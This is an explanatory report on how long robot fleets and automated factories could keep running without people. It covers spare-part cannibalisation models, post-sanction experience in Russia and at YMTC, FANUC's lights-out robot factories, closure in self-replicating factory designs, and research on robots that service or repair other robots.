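The owner could prepare for a longer interruption by buying more spares. Ten years without deliveries would require about 2,070 gearboxes, or two for every robot. Allowing for chance variation adds less than 4% to the expected demand over such a long period, so almost all the cost comes from the expected failures. The same calculation applies to every other part with a five-year life, so the owner would have to buy about two spares for each one in use. Some parts would also deteriorate in storage. Rubber seals harden, grease separates and battery cells lose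 capacity.

### Taking parts from broken robots

When spare parts run out, cannibalising some robots can keep others running, and a simple model shows how much this can help.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 identical robots, each with ten types of part that it can't work without. Every part fails at random and has a mean life of five years. A robot stops as soon as any one of its ten parts fails, so it stops at ten times the rate of a single part and has a mean life of six months. After a year, the share still running is e^(−2), or about 14%.

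Most of the parts in a stopped robot still work. If ten robots have stopped, each with a different broken part, a technician can take one apart and use its parts to repair the other nine, so the fleet loses only one robot.

Counting parts across the whole fleet gives the same result. After a year, e^(−0.2), or about 82%, of the parts of each type still work, including gearboxes, motors and encoders. If any working part can go into any robot, there are enough complete sets for about 82% of the fleet.

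| Time without new parts | Still running, no swaps | Still running, any part into any robot |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 368 | 905 |
| 1 year | 135 | 819 |
| 2 years | 18 | 670 |
| 3 years | 2 | 549 |
| 5 years | 0 | 368 |

The right-hand column is slightly too high because chance makes some types of part scarcer than others, and the scarcest type limits the number of complete robots. Correcting for this lowers the one-year figure for 1,000 robots from 819 to about 800, if parts age at the same rate in storage as in use.

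The robots also have to be the same model. If the thousand robots were split evenly among a hundred incompatible models, chance would matter much more, and only about 620 would be running after a year. The fleet of a company that buys from whichever supplier is cheapest that month would fall somewhere between these two cases.

Some parts break when a technician removes them, but this matters less than I expected. Even if half the removed parts broke, about 70% of the fleet would still be running after a year. The technician would have to take apart nearly two robots, instead of one, for every ten failures, but without the salvaged parts all ten would be lost.

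Even with swaps, a fleet shrinks faster when its parts have uneven lifetimes. Suppose one of the ten parts has a mean life of only one year and the other nine last nine years each on average. A robot without swaps still has a mean life of six months. But with swaps, only 37% of the fleet is running after a year, because only 37% of the short-lived parts still work. The technicians would have plenty of spare motors and gearboxes, but couldn't use them without more of the short-lived part.

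Salvaging parts from broken robots helps even less when the parts wear out rather than fail at random. In a ten-year-old fleet, the salvaged gearboxes are also ten years old, so a technician who fits one may have to replace it a few months later.

Above all, the swaps require labour. The model includes about 1,630 successful swaps in the first year, or more than four a day. If each takes four hours, including diagnosis and recalibration, that is enough work for about three full-time technicians. Their work would leave about 680 more robots running at the end of the year. Without them, or robots that can do the same job, the fleet's numbers would be those in the left-hand column, even though its broken machines are full of good parts.

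### Russian factories after 2022

Some factories have lost a manufacturer's support but kept their own technicians. A fleet that lost both would presumably stop sooner, so these cases can only give an upper limit on how long machines last without people.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, ABB, FANUC, Siemens and the machine-tool maker DMG Mori stopped deliveries to Russia or left the country. An assembly line can run out of components long before its robots run out of spare parts, and the first big stoppages had little to do with broken robots. AvtoVAZ, Russia's largest carmaker, stood idle for much of that spring because it lacked imported components for its cars. It resumed production in June with a simplified Lada that had no airbags or anti-lock brakes.

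After losing support, Russian owners bought spare parts through traders in countries such as Turkey and China, usually at higher prices, and ordered Chinese machine tools instead of German and Japanese ones. Independent technicians took over some of the servicing.

Software was sometimes a bigger obstacle than physical parts. Many Japanese and German machine tools contain a sensor that locks the machine if somebody moves it, and the owner needs a code from the manufacturer to unlock it. Manufacturers introduced these locks to keep their machines out of foreign weapons factories. The locks also make it harder to resell machines or strip them for parts, because a machine in perfect condition can be unusable in its new location.

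There is no good public count of how many Russian robots and machine tools have failed for lack of parts, so this case can't test the model's numbers. Aircraft are a clearer example of the method. By August 2022, about five months after Western suppliers cut off parts, Aeroflot was reportedly dismantling some jets for spares, including a nearly new Airbus A350. Swapping parts is easier for airlines than for most factories because airlines keep detailed records of every component and have highly trained mechanics.

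### Chinese chip plants after October 2022

The withdrawal of American support from Chinese chip plants is better documented. In October 2022, the US government restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China and barred Americans from helping certain Chinese plants without a licence. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of the flash memory used in phones and data centres, was among the companies most affected.

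Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, the three big American toolmakers, began withdrawing staff, including engineers, from YMTC within days, according to Transport Topics' *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory*. Lam told its American employees not to serve customers in China until further notice, S&P Global reported. YMTC also let a number of its own core employees with US citizenship resign to avoid breaking the rules, according to TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory's Efforts at Tech Catch Up may* (2022).

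At the time, many people expected serious trouble. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* predicted that YMTC would eventually have to cut production, or even stop it, if its own staff couldn't install new tools and repair the old ones. The article considered a complete stop unlikely. Nobody outside the company knew whether its engineers could service American machines.

Parts that need regular replacement became a concern within about a year. One example is the *electrostatic chuck*, a plate that uses electric charge to hold a silicon wafer in place while a machine etches or coats it. In 2023, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*, YMTC was working urgently with Chinese suppliers on copies of such parts for its Lam machines and looking for foreign maintenance companies outside the United States. One of the newspaper's sources feared that a lack of maintenance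 and spares would gradually lower the plant's *yield*, the share of its chips that work.

A worn or poorly maintained chipmaking tool may keep processing as many wafers as before while more of the chips on them turn out faulty. Industrial robots can decline in a similar way, for example when a worn gearbox makes a weld land slightly off target.

There are signs that yields suffered, although replacing the tools may have contributed as much as poor maintenance. In 2024, a new YMTC chip made with Chinese equipment had 70 fewer layers of memory cells than an earlier one, and analysts blamed lower yields, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's 3D NAND leader YMTC gradually switching to homegrown chipmaking tools*. The company also lost 19.2 billion yuan in 2023, but Global Times' *Chinese chipmaker YMTC files for $4.6 billion STAR market IPO* reports that memory prices had collapsed worldwide,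 so the loss is little evidence of poor maintenance.

By 2026, YMTC had recovered. It used 98% of its production capacity in the first quarter, had about 14% of world flash-memory shipments in the second and made a chip with 294 layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's YMTC aims to become the world's largest NAND maker*. The capacity figure doesn't measure how many of the chips were faulty, but YMTC could hardly have been running nearly all its machines three and a half years after the engineers left if it couldn't repair them.

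Chinese companies used several workarounds to get this far. Some bought second-hand sensors, optical parts and wafer stages, partly from tools dismantled abroad. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* reports that independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated the parts. An industry executive told Nikkei Asia, in *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia amid supply chain*, that Chinese chipmakers were taking consumable parts from one machine to repair others. This is the same cannibalisation as in the earlier example.

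New Chinese tools helped too, but they take a long time to introduce. A plant typically needs 18 to 24 months to prove that a new etching or coating machine is reliable enough for an advanced production line, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking*. Chinese plants now buy roughly 35% of their equipment from domestic suppliers, up from about 25% a year earlier. For lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, the share is below 5%.

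The recovery is less impressive because China still had access to foreign suppliers. Nikkei Asia found that the same three American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion there in fiscal 2025. Kevin Kurland, a former official at the US Department of Commerce, said that Europe and Japan can supply many of the parts that listed Chinese toolmakers can't get from the United States. YMTC has been under stricter American controls than most Chinese companies since December 2022, but it could still draw on this wider market and on a great deal of government money.

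SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had yield losses connected with equipment maintenance in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. It also reportedly owns foreign tools that it can't use because the suppliers no longer provide spare parts and service on normal terms.

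## Robots that build robots

A fleet that could make its own replacements would depend far less on outside suppliers. The best-known attempt is by FANUC, which uses its own robots to make more robots at a group of factories in Japan, most of them near Mount Fuji. According to a claim that has circulated for more than 20 years, these robots build about 50 robots a day and run for up to 30 days with nobody present.

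### Where the 30-day claim comes from

Christopher Null and Brian Caulfield published both numbers in a June 2003 article for the magazine Business 2.0. The article was about *lights-out production*, in which a factory runs for a stated period with nobody on the floor, and it dated FANUC's use of the practice to 2001. Gary Zywiol, a vice president at FANUC's American subsidiary, told them the company turned off the heating and air conditioning as well as the lights.

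Publications kept repeating these figures after FANUC's factory had changed. Wheeler (2015), in *Lights-Out Manufacturing*, repeated Zywiol's remark. *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021), from the American trade association AMT, still gave 50 robots a day and 30 days as current figures. Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) attributed them only to "one estimate". Fifty robots a day is about 1,500 a month, whereas the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) put FANUC's output at around 8,000 a month during the recovery from the pandemic. By late 2023 the company could make more than 15,000 a month, according to FANUC's *NEWS 2023-Ⅲ* (2023).

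The 30 days probably refer to the machining of metal parts. At a trade fair in Chicago, FANUC Robotics (2006) showed a small copy of a production cell from its parent company's factory and advertised it as "capable of 720 hours of unmanned operation", or 30 days. Robots in the cell picked parts from a pile, loaded them into a machine tool, removed the sharp edges and stacked them. Kusuda (2008), in *Direct input and output system*, also described a 720-hour system at FANUC. He complained that most reports on it praised the robots but overlooked the automated equipment that moved materials in and out. The popular version may therefore combine two true statements, one about how many robots FANUC built and one about how long its machining cells could run.

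Robots were assembling other robots by 1996. Hartley (1983), in *Fanuc switches to robot assembly*, reported that a new FANUC factory used many robots to assemble motors. Sakakibara, Terada and Ban (1996), in *An Innovative Automatic Assembly System*, described a two-armed robot, with cameras and force sensors on its wrists, that assembled small robots in regular production. But they noted that assembly had always been far less automated than machining.

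FANUC's current claims are more modest than the legend. Its *Introduction of Factories* describes unmanned operation "for long hours, including nights and weekends" only for the factories that machine parts.

### Running with the lights out

Machine-tool makers were running factories unattended long before 2001. *Japan builds factory with no workers*, a newspaper report from November 1981, describes a Yamazaki plant with two shifts of six people. The second shift went home at midnight, and the machines ran unattended for the next eight hours. Seisanzai Japan's *Next-generation smart factory with 30% increase in MC production capacity* (2019) reported that another Japanese machine-tool plant could run unmanned for up to 72 hours.

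Yamazaki, which now trades as Mazak, later aimed for 30 days, or 720 hours, of unmanned running at its British factory. According to *e-Bot Cell proves itself at MAZAK* (2008), a FANUC robot loaded castings of up to 140 kg into a lathe. The machining manager, Dave Simkin, said that "720 hours runs off the lips quite easily" until you think about everything that has to last that long. The lathe needed enough cutting fluid, spare tools to replace blunt ones, and occasionally new jaws for the chuck, which clamps the part. Each part took hours to cut, so the robot had few chances to grip one badly. At 300 parts a month, it had to load one only every 2.4 hours if it ran without a break. An operator also loaded a second lathe by hand, so somebody was in the area for two shifts a day.

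FANUC has since automated two of the three jobs on Simkin's list. At the motor-parts factory it opened in June 2024, machines change the chuck jaws and supply the cutting fluid, according to FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory*.

Brief stoppages may be harder to eliminate than planned jobs. *Unmanned Production Using Intelligent Robots* (Yamafuji, 2009) describes an investigation of seven plants, which found that one of the most frequent problems on automatic assembly lines was a part that fed badly and halted the line. Even where machines did all the direct work, people had to stay on to restart the line. After experiments on a pilot plant, Yamafuji was confident that intelligent robots could replace these workers. At FANUC's machining factory in Tsukuba, software avoids some of these stoppages by trying again when a camera fails to find a part.

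Under the exponential formula from the first section, a cell has a 90% chance of getting through a 60-hour weekend if it averages about 570 hours between stoppages that require a person. For the same chance of lasting 30 days, it needs to average about 6,800 hours. Tsukuba has 13 such cells, and for a 90% chance that all of them last 30 days, each would need to average nearly 89,000 hours, or about ten years, between stoppages. A factory can tolerate a few stopped cells, so the practical requirement is lower, but running for a month still requires much more reliable cells than running for a weekend.

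Lights-out (unattended) production works best for simple, repetitive jobs. *Working Without Workers*, an older press article, describes a Rhode Island company whose presses run unattended for one shift a day, stamping out the cutters on dental-floss containers. Fabco-Air, a Florida maker of air-powered actuators, also runs machines unattended, but with more varied products. According to Machine Design, its staff set up the lathes by day and leave them running all night and all weekend. In the early years, a machine that stopped automatically telephoned an employee, who had to get out of bed and drive in. Operators now check an app and decide whether the problem is worth the trip.

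Shinichi Tanzawa, then head of FANUC's European business, said in Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example* (2021) that only a handful of people work in some of the company's factories and that engineers get an alarm on their phones when something goes wrong. In *More Robots = More Jobs*, Anderson (2014) describes visiting one of these factories, a hall the size of an arena where the only worker in sight was carrying what looked like cleaning or lubricating equipment.

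### How FANUC makes an arm

FANUC uses robots throughout the casting of its motor parts, including to unload them and trim the edges. The parts of a robot arm arrive at Tsukuba as rough metal castings in random heaps. According to FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory*, robots pick them out with an electromagnet or a suction gripper, and driverless carts take them to machining cells, each with four to six machine tools and as many robots. A large robot then holds each part while a small one removes the burrs. A machine checks the dimensions automatically, but FANUC says that visual inspection and screw inspection are still difficult to automate. A conveyor carries the finished parts to the robot factory next door.

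Other factories make the motors and electronics. In most modern motor plants, machines wind the copper coils, though workers may still connect the wire ends by hand. FANUC describes its motor production as highly automated, from fetching parts to packing the finished motors. Robots also do every step of assembling the amplifiers that power the motors, starting with installing ready-made circuit boards.

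FANUC first attempted complete automation with the steel cabinet for its controller. Robots have cut, bent, welded and painted these cabinets since 2000, according to FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*. The first building had frequent small stoppages and trouble with the robots' cables. Over the next two decades, FANUC fixed much of this with cameras, better cable routing, wireless devices and equipment that cleans the dies automatically. Even so, FANUC's goal for the latest rebuild is to run for long hours "with minimal staff".

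Final assembly needs the most people. The Tsukuba robot factory has both automatic assembly cells and manual steps, and FANUC has introduced cobots in the manual steps to tighten bolts more consistently and with fewer workers. Threading the cables through the joints is probably done by hand, because a cable changes shape whenever a robot touches it. The finished arms then travel automatically to a test area, where they run continuously before inspection and shipping.

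| Step | What machines do at FANUC | What still takes people, or probably does |
|---|---|---|
| Casting motor parts | Casting, unloading, trimming | Changing and repairing dies |
| Machining | Loading, cutting, deburring, measuring | Visual and screw inspection |
| Motors | Most assembly, testing and packing | Some wiring |
| Amplifiers and cabinets | Nearly everything | A small staff for stoppages |
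| Final assembly | Some steps, in automatic cells | Manual steps, probably including the cables |
| Testing | Transport and continuous running | Some of the final inspection |

FANUC had automated about 80% of the assembly work across all its products by 2017, according to a Bloomberg profile quoted in Slashdot's *The Factory Where Robots Build Robots*. Automating the rest may take disproportionately long. An expert quoted by Assembly, an American trade magazine, says that eliminating the last 30% of human operators is "inherently expensive". One person can do a dozen small jobs in an hour, but a company that automates those jobs may have to design a dozen devices and leave most of them idle.

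FANUC has enough robots to do the work. It had more than 4,000 in its own factories in 2021, so at 8,000 a month it could have replaced them all with two weeks' production. The cost of automating the last steps limits it, as does its dependence on other companies for materials and components.

### Dark factories in China

Some of the most publicised lights-out plants, often called *dark factories*, are now in China, but the most famous one makes phones rather than robots. Xiaomi's factory in the Changping district of Beijing has 11 automated lines and a capacity of 10 million phones a year, or about one every three seconds, though some headlines give the rate as one a second.

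Far more automation is worth its cost in a phone factory than in a robot factory. FANUC makes 8,000 robots a month, or 96,000 a year, in many different models. Xiaomi can spread the cost of each automated step over about a hundred times as many products, which are small, light and nearly identical. The chips, screens and batteries arrive ready-made, so the lines do only a small part of the work of making a phone.

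ABB's factory in Shanghai is a closer comparison because it makes industrial robots. The company opened it in December 2022 at a cost of $150 million and advertised it as a place where robots make robots. Mobile robots carry parts between separate production cells, which are used instead of one long assembly line. ABB said its robots would take over jobs such as driving screws and moving materials so that employees could do more demanding work. The factory does routine production and, like FANUC's, uses both robots and people.

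### Humanoids on the production line

Humanoids could in principle do the odd jobs that don't justify a dedicated machine. Several companies say their humanoids will help build more humanoids, but these claims refer to very different stages of development. In a demonstration, a robot does a chosen task under conditions its maker controls. In a pilot, the robot works in a real factory for a limited time, with people ready to take over. In routine production, the factory's output depends on the robot.

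FANUC Robotics demonstrated three robot arms assembling a gearbox at the Chicago fair in 2006. Two arms fitted gears into a housing, a third inserted the bolts, and one of the first two pretended to tighten them. Then all three took the gearbox apart and started again. The robots could do precise assembly, but they handled the same few parts repeatedly, and the gearbox never had to work.

Most of the humanoid announcements are plans or pilots. In March 2025, the American company Figure announced BotQ, a factory with a planned capacity of up to 12,000 humanoids a year, and said that its own robots would help build them. A month earlier, its competitor Apptronik had made a deal for the contract manufacturer Jabil to build its Apollo humanoid. Some of the new Apollos were to be tested in Jabil's factories on jobs such as sorting parts, delivering them to the line and assembling small units.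 The companies hoped that Apollos would eventually build other Apollos. Elon Musk has gone furthest, comparing Tesla's Optimus to a von Neumann machine, a hypothetical machine that can copy itself from raw materials.

The first jobs on these lists contribute less to self-reproduction than they seem to. FANUC already moves parts to its assembly cells with conveyors and driverless carts, so a humanoid that carries boxes would replace equipment that works well. A humanoid would make more difference in the manual steps of final assembly, especially cabling. This work requires dexterity, and hands are among the humanoids' weakest parts. By UBTech's own figures, quoted earlier, its Walker S2 is 30 to 50% as productive as a person.

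Humanoids could be useful in assembly even if they were less productive per hour than people. A robot that works at 40% of human speed for 20 hours a day does as much as a person in an eight-hour shift. If it made no more mistakes than a person and needed little help, a manufacturer could make up for its slowness by using more robots. The numbers to look for are the share of assembly steps that humanoids perform in routine production and how often someone has to intervene.

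### Closure and the lunar factory

A factory could automate every step in the table and still depend completely on deliveries. Automation refers to who does the work inside the building, while closure also covers the parts, materials and energy brought in from outside. FANUC makes its own motors, amplifiers and cabinets, but it buys metal, magnets and chips.

The most thorough early work on closure dates from the summer of 1980, when NASA brought engineers and academics to the University of Santa Clara in California to study automation in space. One team designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. A rocket would deliver a "seed" of about 100 tonnes, including robots to dig up lunar soil, chemical plants to separate its elements, and machines to make and assemble parts. Running on solar power, the seed would build a complete copy of itself in about a year.

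The team asked whether the factory could make every kind of part it contained, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. A factory that can cast every gear it needs but takes three years to make a one-year supply is not fast enough. The team asked the same questions about energy and information, since the copy would need its own power supply and the instructions for building the next one.

The study described 90 to 96% closure by mass as a realistic goal for materials. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics and precision bearings. This is a sensible compromise for one factory, but imports grow as fast as the number of factories. If every factory copied itself once a year, there would be 512 new ones in the tenth year. Even with 96% closure, each would need four tonnes from Earth, or about 2,000 tonnes in that year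 alone.

Much of the design was untested, and nobody has built anything like it. The book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists the functions of an automatic factory, among them materials handling, assembly, inspection, and a central computer system that tracks everything, including maintenance. FANUC's factories do most of the handling and monitoring without people, but they automate assembly and inspection only in part. FANUC doesn't extract metals from soil or make chips from sand.

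### Why one missing chip matters

The same arithmetic works for a fleet on Earth. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 robots that weigh 60 kg each, and a fifth of them wear out every year. Replacing those 200 robots takes 12,000 kg of parts. With 90% closure, the fleet can make 10,800 kg of that, and the owner has to import the other 1,200 kg, or 6 kg per replacement robot.

Those percentages are by weight, but a light part can be as necessary as a heavy one. Suppose the chips in each robot weigh 100 grams. A factory that could make everything except the chips would have a closure of more than 99.8% by mass, but it couldn't finish any robots if the chips stopped arriving.

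The number of robots a factory can complete depends on whichever part is scarcest:

robots completed = the smallest value of (supply of a part / number of that part per robot).

If the factory has enough frames, motors and batteries for 200 robots but only five processors, and each robot needs one, it can complete only five robots. Making more frames would raise the closure by mass without letting the factory complete any more robots. Counting types of part instead of kilograms has the same problem. If the factory can make 499 of a robot's 500 types of part, it has 99.8% closure by that measure but still can't complete a robot without the remaining part.

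Chips are light enough to stockpile easily. Chips for 200 robots would weigh only 20 kg a year, so a ten-year supply would weigh 200 kg and fit in a small van. Chips also keep much better than batteries or rubber seals. A fleet with a stockpile could go on building robots for years without a chip plant, but only to the same design and only until the stock ran out. Bearings, lubricant and battery cells imported by the tonne would be harder to stockpile.

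The example also leaves out the factory's machines, which wear out too. If the equipment weighed 50 tonnes and lasted 20 years on average, replacing it would take another 2,500 kg a year, about a fifth as much as the robots. Cutting metal also creates waste. If a third of each casting ended up as shavings, 12,000 kg of finished metal parts would require 18,000 kg of castings, and the factory would have to melt down the shavings or import more metal. When robot makers quote the share of components they make in-house, they usually count neither the replacement equipment nor the wasted metal.

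### RepRap, a printer that prints printer parts

In 2005, the engineer Adrian Bowyer started a small test of closure, a project called RepRap, at the University of Bath in England. He wanted a cheap 3D printer that could make as many of its own parts as possible. The printer melts a plastic thread and lays it down in thin layers, a method that suits brackets, corner pieces and gears. In 2008, his team assembled a working copy from parts that the first machine had printed.

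The early RepRap 3D printer printed about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. The motors, electronics, steel rods and heated nozzle were bought, and the project's members called these parts "vitamins". The printed share by mass was presumably lower, because motors and steel rods are heavier than plastic brackets. The printer didn't make its own plastic, and a person had to assemble the copy.

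RepRap spread widely despite its low closure. Many companies sold the parts it couldn't make, and those parts were cheap, so thousands of people could build a printer at home and then print parts for their friends. Higher closure might even have slowed its spread, since a printer that wound its own motors would have been far more complicated. Because the design relies on electronics that people can easily buy, it would be almost useless on the Moon.

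The Czech company Prusa Research routinely prints plastic parts for its new printers on hundreds of its own machines, and employees assemble the finished product. A robot can do one of the remaining jobs, removing finished prints. According to Machine Design, up to 16 printers at Athena 3D, a printing company in Arizona, used to stand idle overnight until somebody changed their print beds. A FANUC cobot now replaces each full bed with a clean one so the next job can start.

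## Robots that service robots

The cobot at Athena 3D services other machines in a small way, but it handles the same object in the same place every time. Repairing a broken machine is harder because somebody first has to find out what is wrong, and the machine may be dirty, bent or stuck in an awkward position.

### The steps of a repair

Machines already do many of the individual steps, though rarely one after another on the same broken robot.

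| Step | In routine use | Only demonstrated | No public example yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | Alarms, timers, wear monitoring | Failure detection from camera images | Reliable detection of faults without a sensor, such as a loosening connector |
| Diagnose it | Fault codes, automatic restarts | Software that narrows down the causes | Hands-on tests, such as shaking an arm's cable |
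| Bring the part | Driverless carts, automated stores | Humanoids that carry parts | Nothing important |
| Open the machine | Hatches built for machines | Remote-controlled robots that cut covers and turn caps in orbit | Unbolting an ordinary robot arm and draining its gears |
| Remove and fit | Batteries, tools, tape cartridges | Modules of small research robots | Replacing an arm's motor, gearbox or internal cable |
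| Recalibrate | Correcting small errors with a camera or probe | Robots that measure their own joints | Full mastering after a new encoder, without people |
| Test and return to work | Electrical self-tests, test runs for new arms | A modular robot that walks off on a replaced part | Clearing an arm for production after a robot has repaired it |

The gaps in the right-hand column are mostly for ordinary industrial arms, which engineers designed for people to service. Automating one step at a time also achieves less than it seems to, because errors accumulate across steps. If a repair had eight steps and a robot got each one right 99% of the time, a person would still have to finish about one repair in 13.

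Diagnosis may be the hardest step, since several faults can produce the same symptom. A robot can avoid much of it by replacing a whole module, because it then only needs to identify which module has failed. Somebody can look for the broken bearing or wire later. Nearly all working examples of robotic servicing rely on replacing modules.

### Batteries

Robots replace batteries more often than any other module. In July 2025, UBTech announced that its Walker S2 humanoid could change its own battery without switching off (EyeShenzhen, *Walker S2 swaps its own battery without powering down*, 2025). The robot has two batteries and can run on one while its arms exchange the other. UBTech says the exchange takes up to three minutes.

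Boston Dynamics, the American robot maker, gives the same battery-swap time for its Atlas humanoid. Its data sheet *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2026) lists a battery life of four hours, or two with heavy lifting, and a charging time of 90 minutes. A robot that had to stop while its battery charged would lose 27% of its time in light work and 43% in heavy work. Swapping batteries reduces the loss to between 1 and 2.5%.

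For a fleet without people, the number of failed swaps matters more than the swap speed that both companies advertise. A thousand Atlas robots doing light work day and night would make about 6,000 swaps a day. If one swap in a thousand jammed, six robots would get stuck every day.

Automated battery swapping has a much longer record in electric cars. The Chinese carmaker Nio has carried out tens of millions of swaps at stations where machinery under the car removes the empty pack and fits a full one. The machinery handles little variation because the car parks in an exact position and its pack is built for swapping.

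Humanoids haven't yet shown that they can do this reliably in ordinary factory work. UBTech began mass production and delivery of the Walker S2 in late 2025, according to a company announcement in AAP's *UBTECH Humanoid Robot Walker S2 Begins Mass Production and Delivery*. But MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that UBTech's partnerships with big technology companies have so far been limited to pilots and concept testing. Airbus, which agreed in 2026 to buy some of the robots, calls its project "early concept testing".

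The production version of Atlas also has limbs that come off in under five minutes, according to The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors*. People presumably remove them, since Boston Dynamics offers its customers a certificate in self-repair, though one Atlas might eventually do it for another. Atlas can repeatedly lift 30 kg, which should be enough to carry a limb of a 90 kg robot, but releasing the old limb and connecting the new one would take much more than strength.

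### Drone docks and robotaxi depots

A drone dock is a weatherproof box where a drone lands, charges and stays between flights. Most docks charge the battery inside the drone, though a few use a robotic arm to swap it for a charged one. With a dock, an operator can fly inspections from hundreds of kilometres away with nobody at the site.

People still have to visit the dock. DJI, the largest drone maker, advertises about six months between services. At each service, technicians clean the equipment and check for wear. At that interval, a thousand docks need about 2,000 visits a year. If the docks are far apart and a technician can reach only two a day, the visits take four or five full-time workers.

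The drone may need maintenance sooner than its dock. If the battery lasts 400 charges and the drone flies eight times a day, the battery wears out in 50 days. A dock that can swap batteries could fit a new one from its small stock, but it can't replace a chipped propeller or fetch a drone that has come down in a field.

Robotaxis rely on people for even simpler work. Waymo's cars drive themselves to a depot, where workers plug them in, clean the cabins and wipe the sensors. Waymo has also paid delivery couriers in Atlanta to close doors that passengers left open, because a car won't drive off with an open door. Waymo's newer vans have powered sliding doors, which remove this problem.

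Automatic charging would save less depot labour than automatic cleaning. If each of the 3,000 cars Waymo had in February 2026 needed two minutes of plugging and unplugging and ten minutes of cleaning a day, the work would take 600 hours a day, enough for 105 full-time employees, and only a sixth of it would be for charging. A cleaning robot would have to deal with spilled drinks, lost phones and whatever else people leave in a taxi. In 2024 Tesla showed a wireless charging system and a robotic arm that vacuums a car, but a demonstration on a tidy car is little evidence that the arm could clean a taxi after a busy night.

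### Data centres

Data centres have used robots to handle storage since the 1980s. In a tape library, a small robot on rails takes a cartridge from its slot and loads it into a drive. Every cartridge has the same shape and a barcode. In normal operation, nobody needs to enter the enclosure.

Replacing failed hardware is a more recent use of robots. In 2021, the Chinese company Alibaba announced a robot that finds and replaces broken hard disks. Microsoft researchers have built prototype robots that handle and clean the delicate optical connectors between computers.

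A hard disk is one of the easiest parts to replace because it slides out of the front of the machine. A leaking cooling pipe or a faulty circuit board may sit behind cables that a technician has to move aside. Most data centres therefore still send a person to make repairs. A robot that can replace disks is also one more machine that technicians must maintain.

### Self-repair research

Research on robots that repair other robots is more than 25 years old, and most of it uses small robots made of interchangeable modules. *Toward a Team of Robots with Repair Capabilities* (Bererton and Khosla, 2000) describes a small forklift-like robot that used a camera to line up and dock with a teammate so that it could replace the teammate's modules.

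In *Towards a team of robots with reconfiguration and repair capabilities* (Bererton and Khosla, 2001), docking was automatic, but a person remotely controlled the repair robot while it removed and replaced ready-made modules on a test bed.

*An analysis of cooperative repair capabilities in a team of robots* (Bererton and Khosla, 2002) compared the productivity of teams whose robots could repair each other with that of teams whose robots could not, and found cases where the ability was unlikely to help. This makes sense if faults are rare, because the robots always carry the extra connectors and tools, which can also break.

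In *A Robot Capable of Autonomous Robotic Team Repair*, Davis (2016) reported knowing of only three projects in which a team of robots built from different kinds of module could repair one of its members. Davis's system, Hex-DMR II, replaces a faulty module with a working one taken from storage or cannibalised from another damaged robot.

Other researchers worked on robots that put themselves back together. In *Towards Robotic Self-reassembly After Explosion*, Yim, Shirmohammadi and colleagues used cameras to help separated pieces find one another and dock. In a demonstration, a person kicked a walking robot, which fell into three clusters of five modules. Each cluster turned itself upright and began to look for the others. The robot needed no spare parts because the kick had separated the modules without breaking them.

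### Columbia's "robot metabolism"

The best-known recent work is *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024), from Columbia University and published in *Science Advances* in 2025. It defines robot metabolism as a process in which robots grow or repair themselves with parts from their surroundings or from other robots. The process may use energy and robot parts from outside, but not other machinery unless it is made of the same parts.

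The robots consist of identical bars, called Truss Links, which Columbia Engineering compares to a magnetic construction toy. Each bar weighs 280 grams and can stretch from 28 to 43 cm. A magnet at each end turns freely, so bars can snap together from almost any angle. One bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. Three can form a triangle that steers around obstacles, and six can form a tetrahedron that moves by toppling over its own edges. In the main experiment, six bars joined into a tetrahedron, which then picked up a seventh to use as a walking stick. This helped the robot move down a slope about two-thirds faster.

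In the experiment closest to a repair, a tetrahedral robot replaced the bar it used as a walking stick. The robot first attached itself to a spare bar nearby. The old bar then shrank and pulled back its magnets, so it fell off and rolled down the slope. The robot toppled twice to get into position, lifted the new bar and walked off a little over six minutes after the start.

An operator controlled the robots from a keyboard in every physical experiment, sometimes by starting a pre-programmed movement. The researchers also built the slopes, a ledge and an obstacle that the bars needed in order to fold into a tetrahedron. They needed 37 attempts to adjust the course and learn the controls, and the first success after the last adjustment came on the sixth try. In another experiment, one robot lifted a flat arrangement of bars so that the bars could form a tetrahedron. That took 61 trials, and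 only three of the last ten worked.

The old walking stick was also unusually easy to remove for a broken part. Wyder and colleagues triggered its release on purpose, which relies on the bar's own motors. A bar is programmed to let go when its battery runs low, while it still has enough power to move. If a motor jammed or the battery failed suddenly, the bar might stay attached.

The spare parts were complete, working bars, each with two motors, a small computer, a Wi-Fi connection and two removable batteries. The materials for each bar cost more than $200. The robots could not make a bar, repair its internal parts or charge its batteries. Connectors and motor shafts sometimes came loose after repeated use, and the researchers suggested a different shaft design. The experiment is good evidence that robots can exchange simple modules, but weak evidence that they can maintain themselves.

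Wyder and colleagues consider practical applications "distant but inevitable", partly because they doubt that engineers will be able to maintain ever more robots by hand. Their strongest argument is that robots need simple, standard building blocks if other robots are to repair them. Few owners would replace a working factory arm with magnetic bars, but engineers can use the same principle in larger machines.

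### Designing machines for robots to service

A data centre in orbit would be too remote for routine visits by technicians, so its designers would have to plan for robotic servicing from the start. In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory works out what this would require. Nobody has built the system, and its failure rates are assumed.

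The example is a one-megawatt data centre made of ten spacecraft, with an eleventh in reserve. Its processors sit in 200 cartridges of 25 kg each. Robots would replace about 400 parts of all kinds a year, but only about 70 because they had failed or worn out. The rest would be planned replacements, many of them upgrades to newer hardware.

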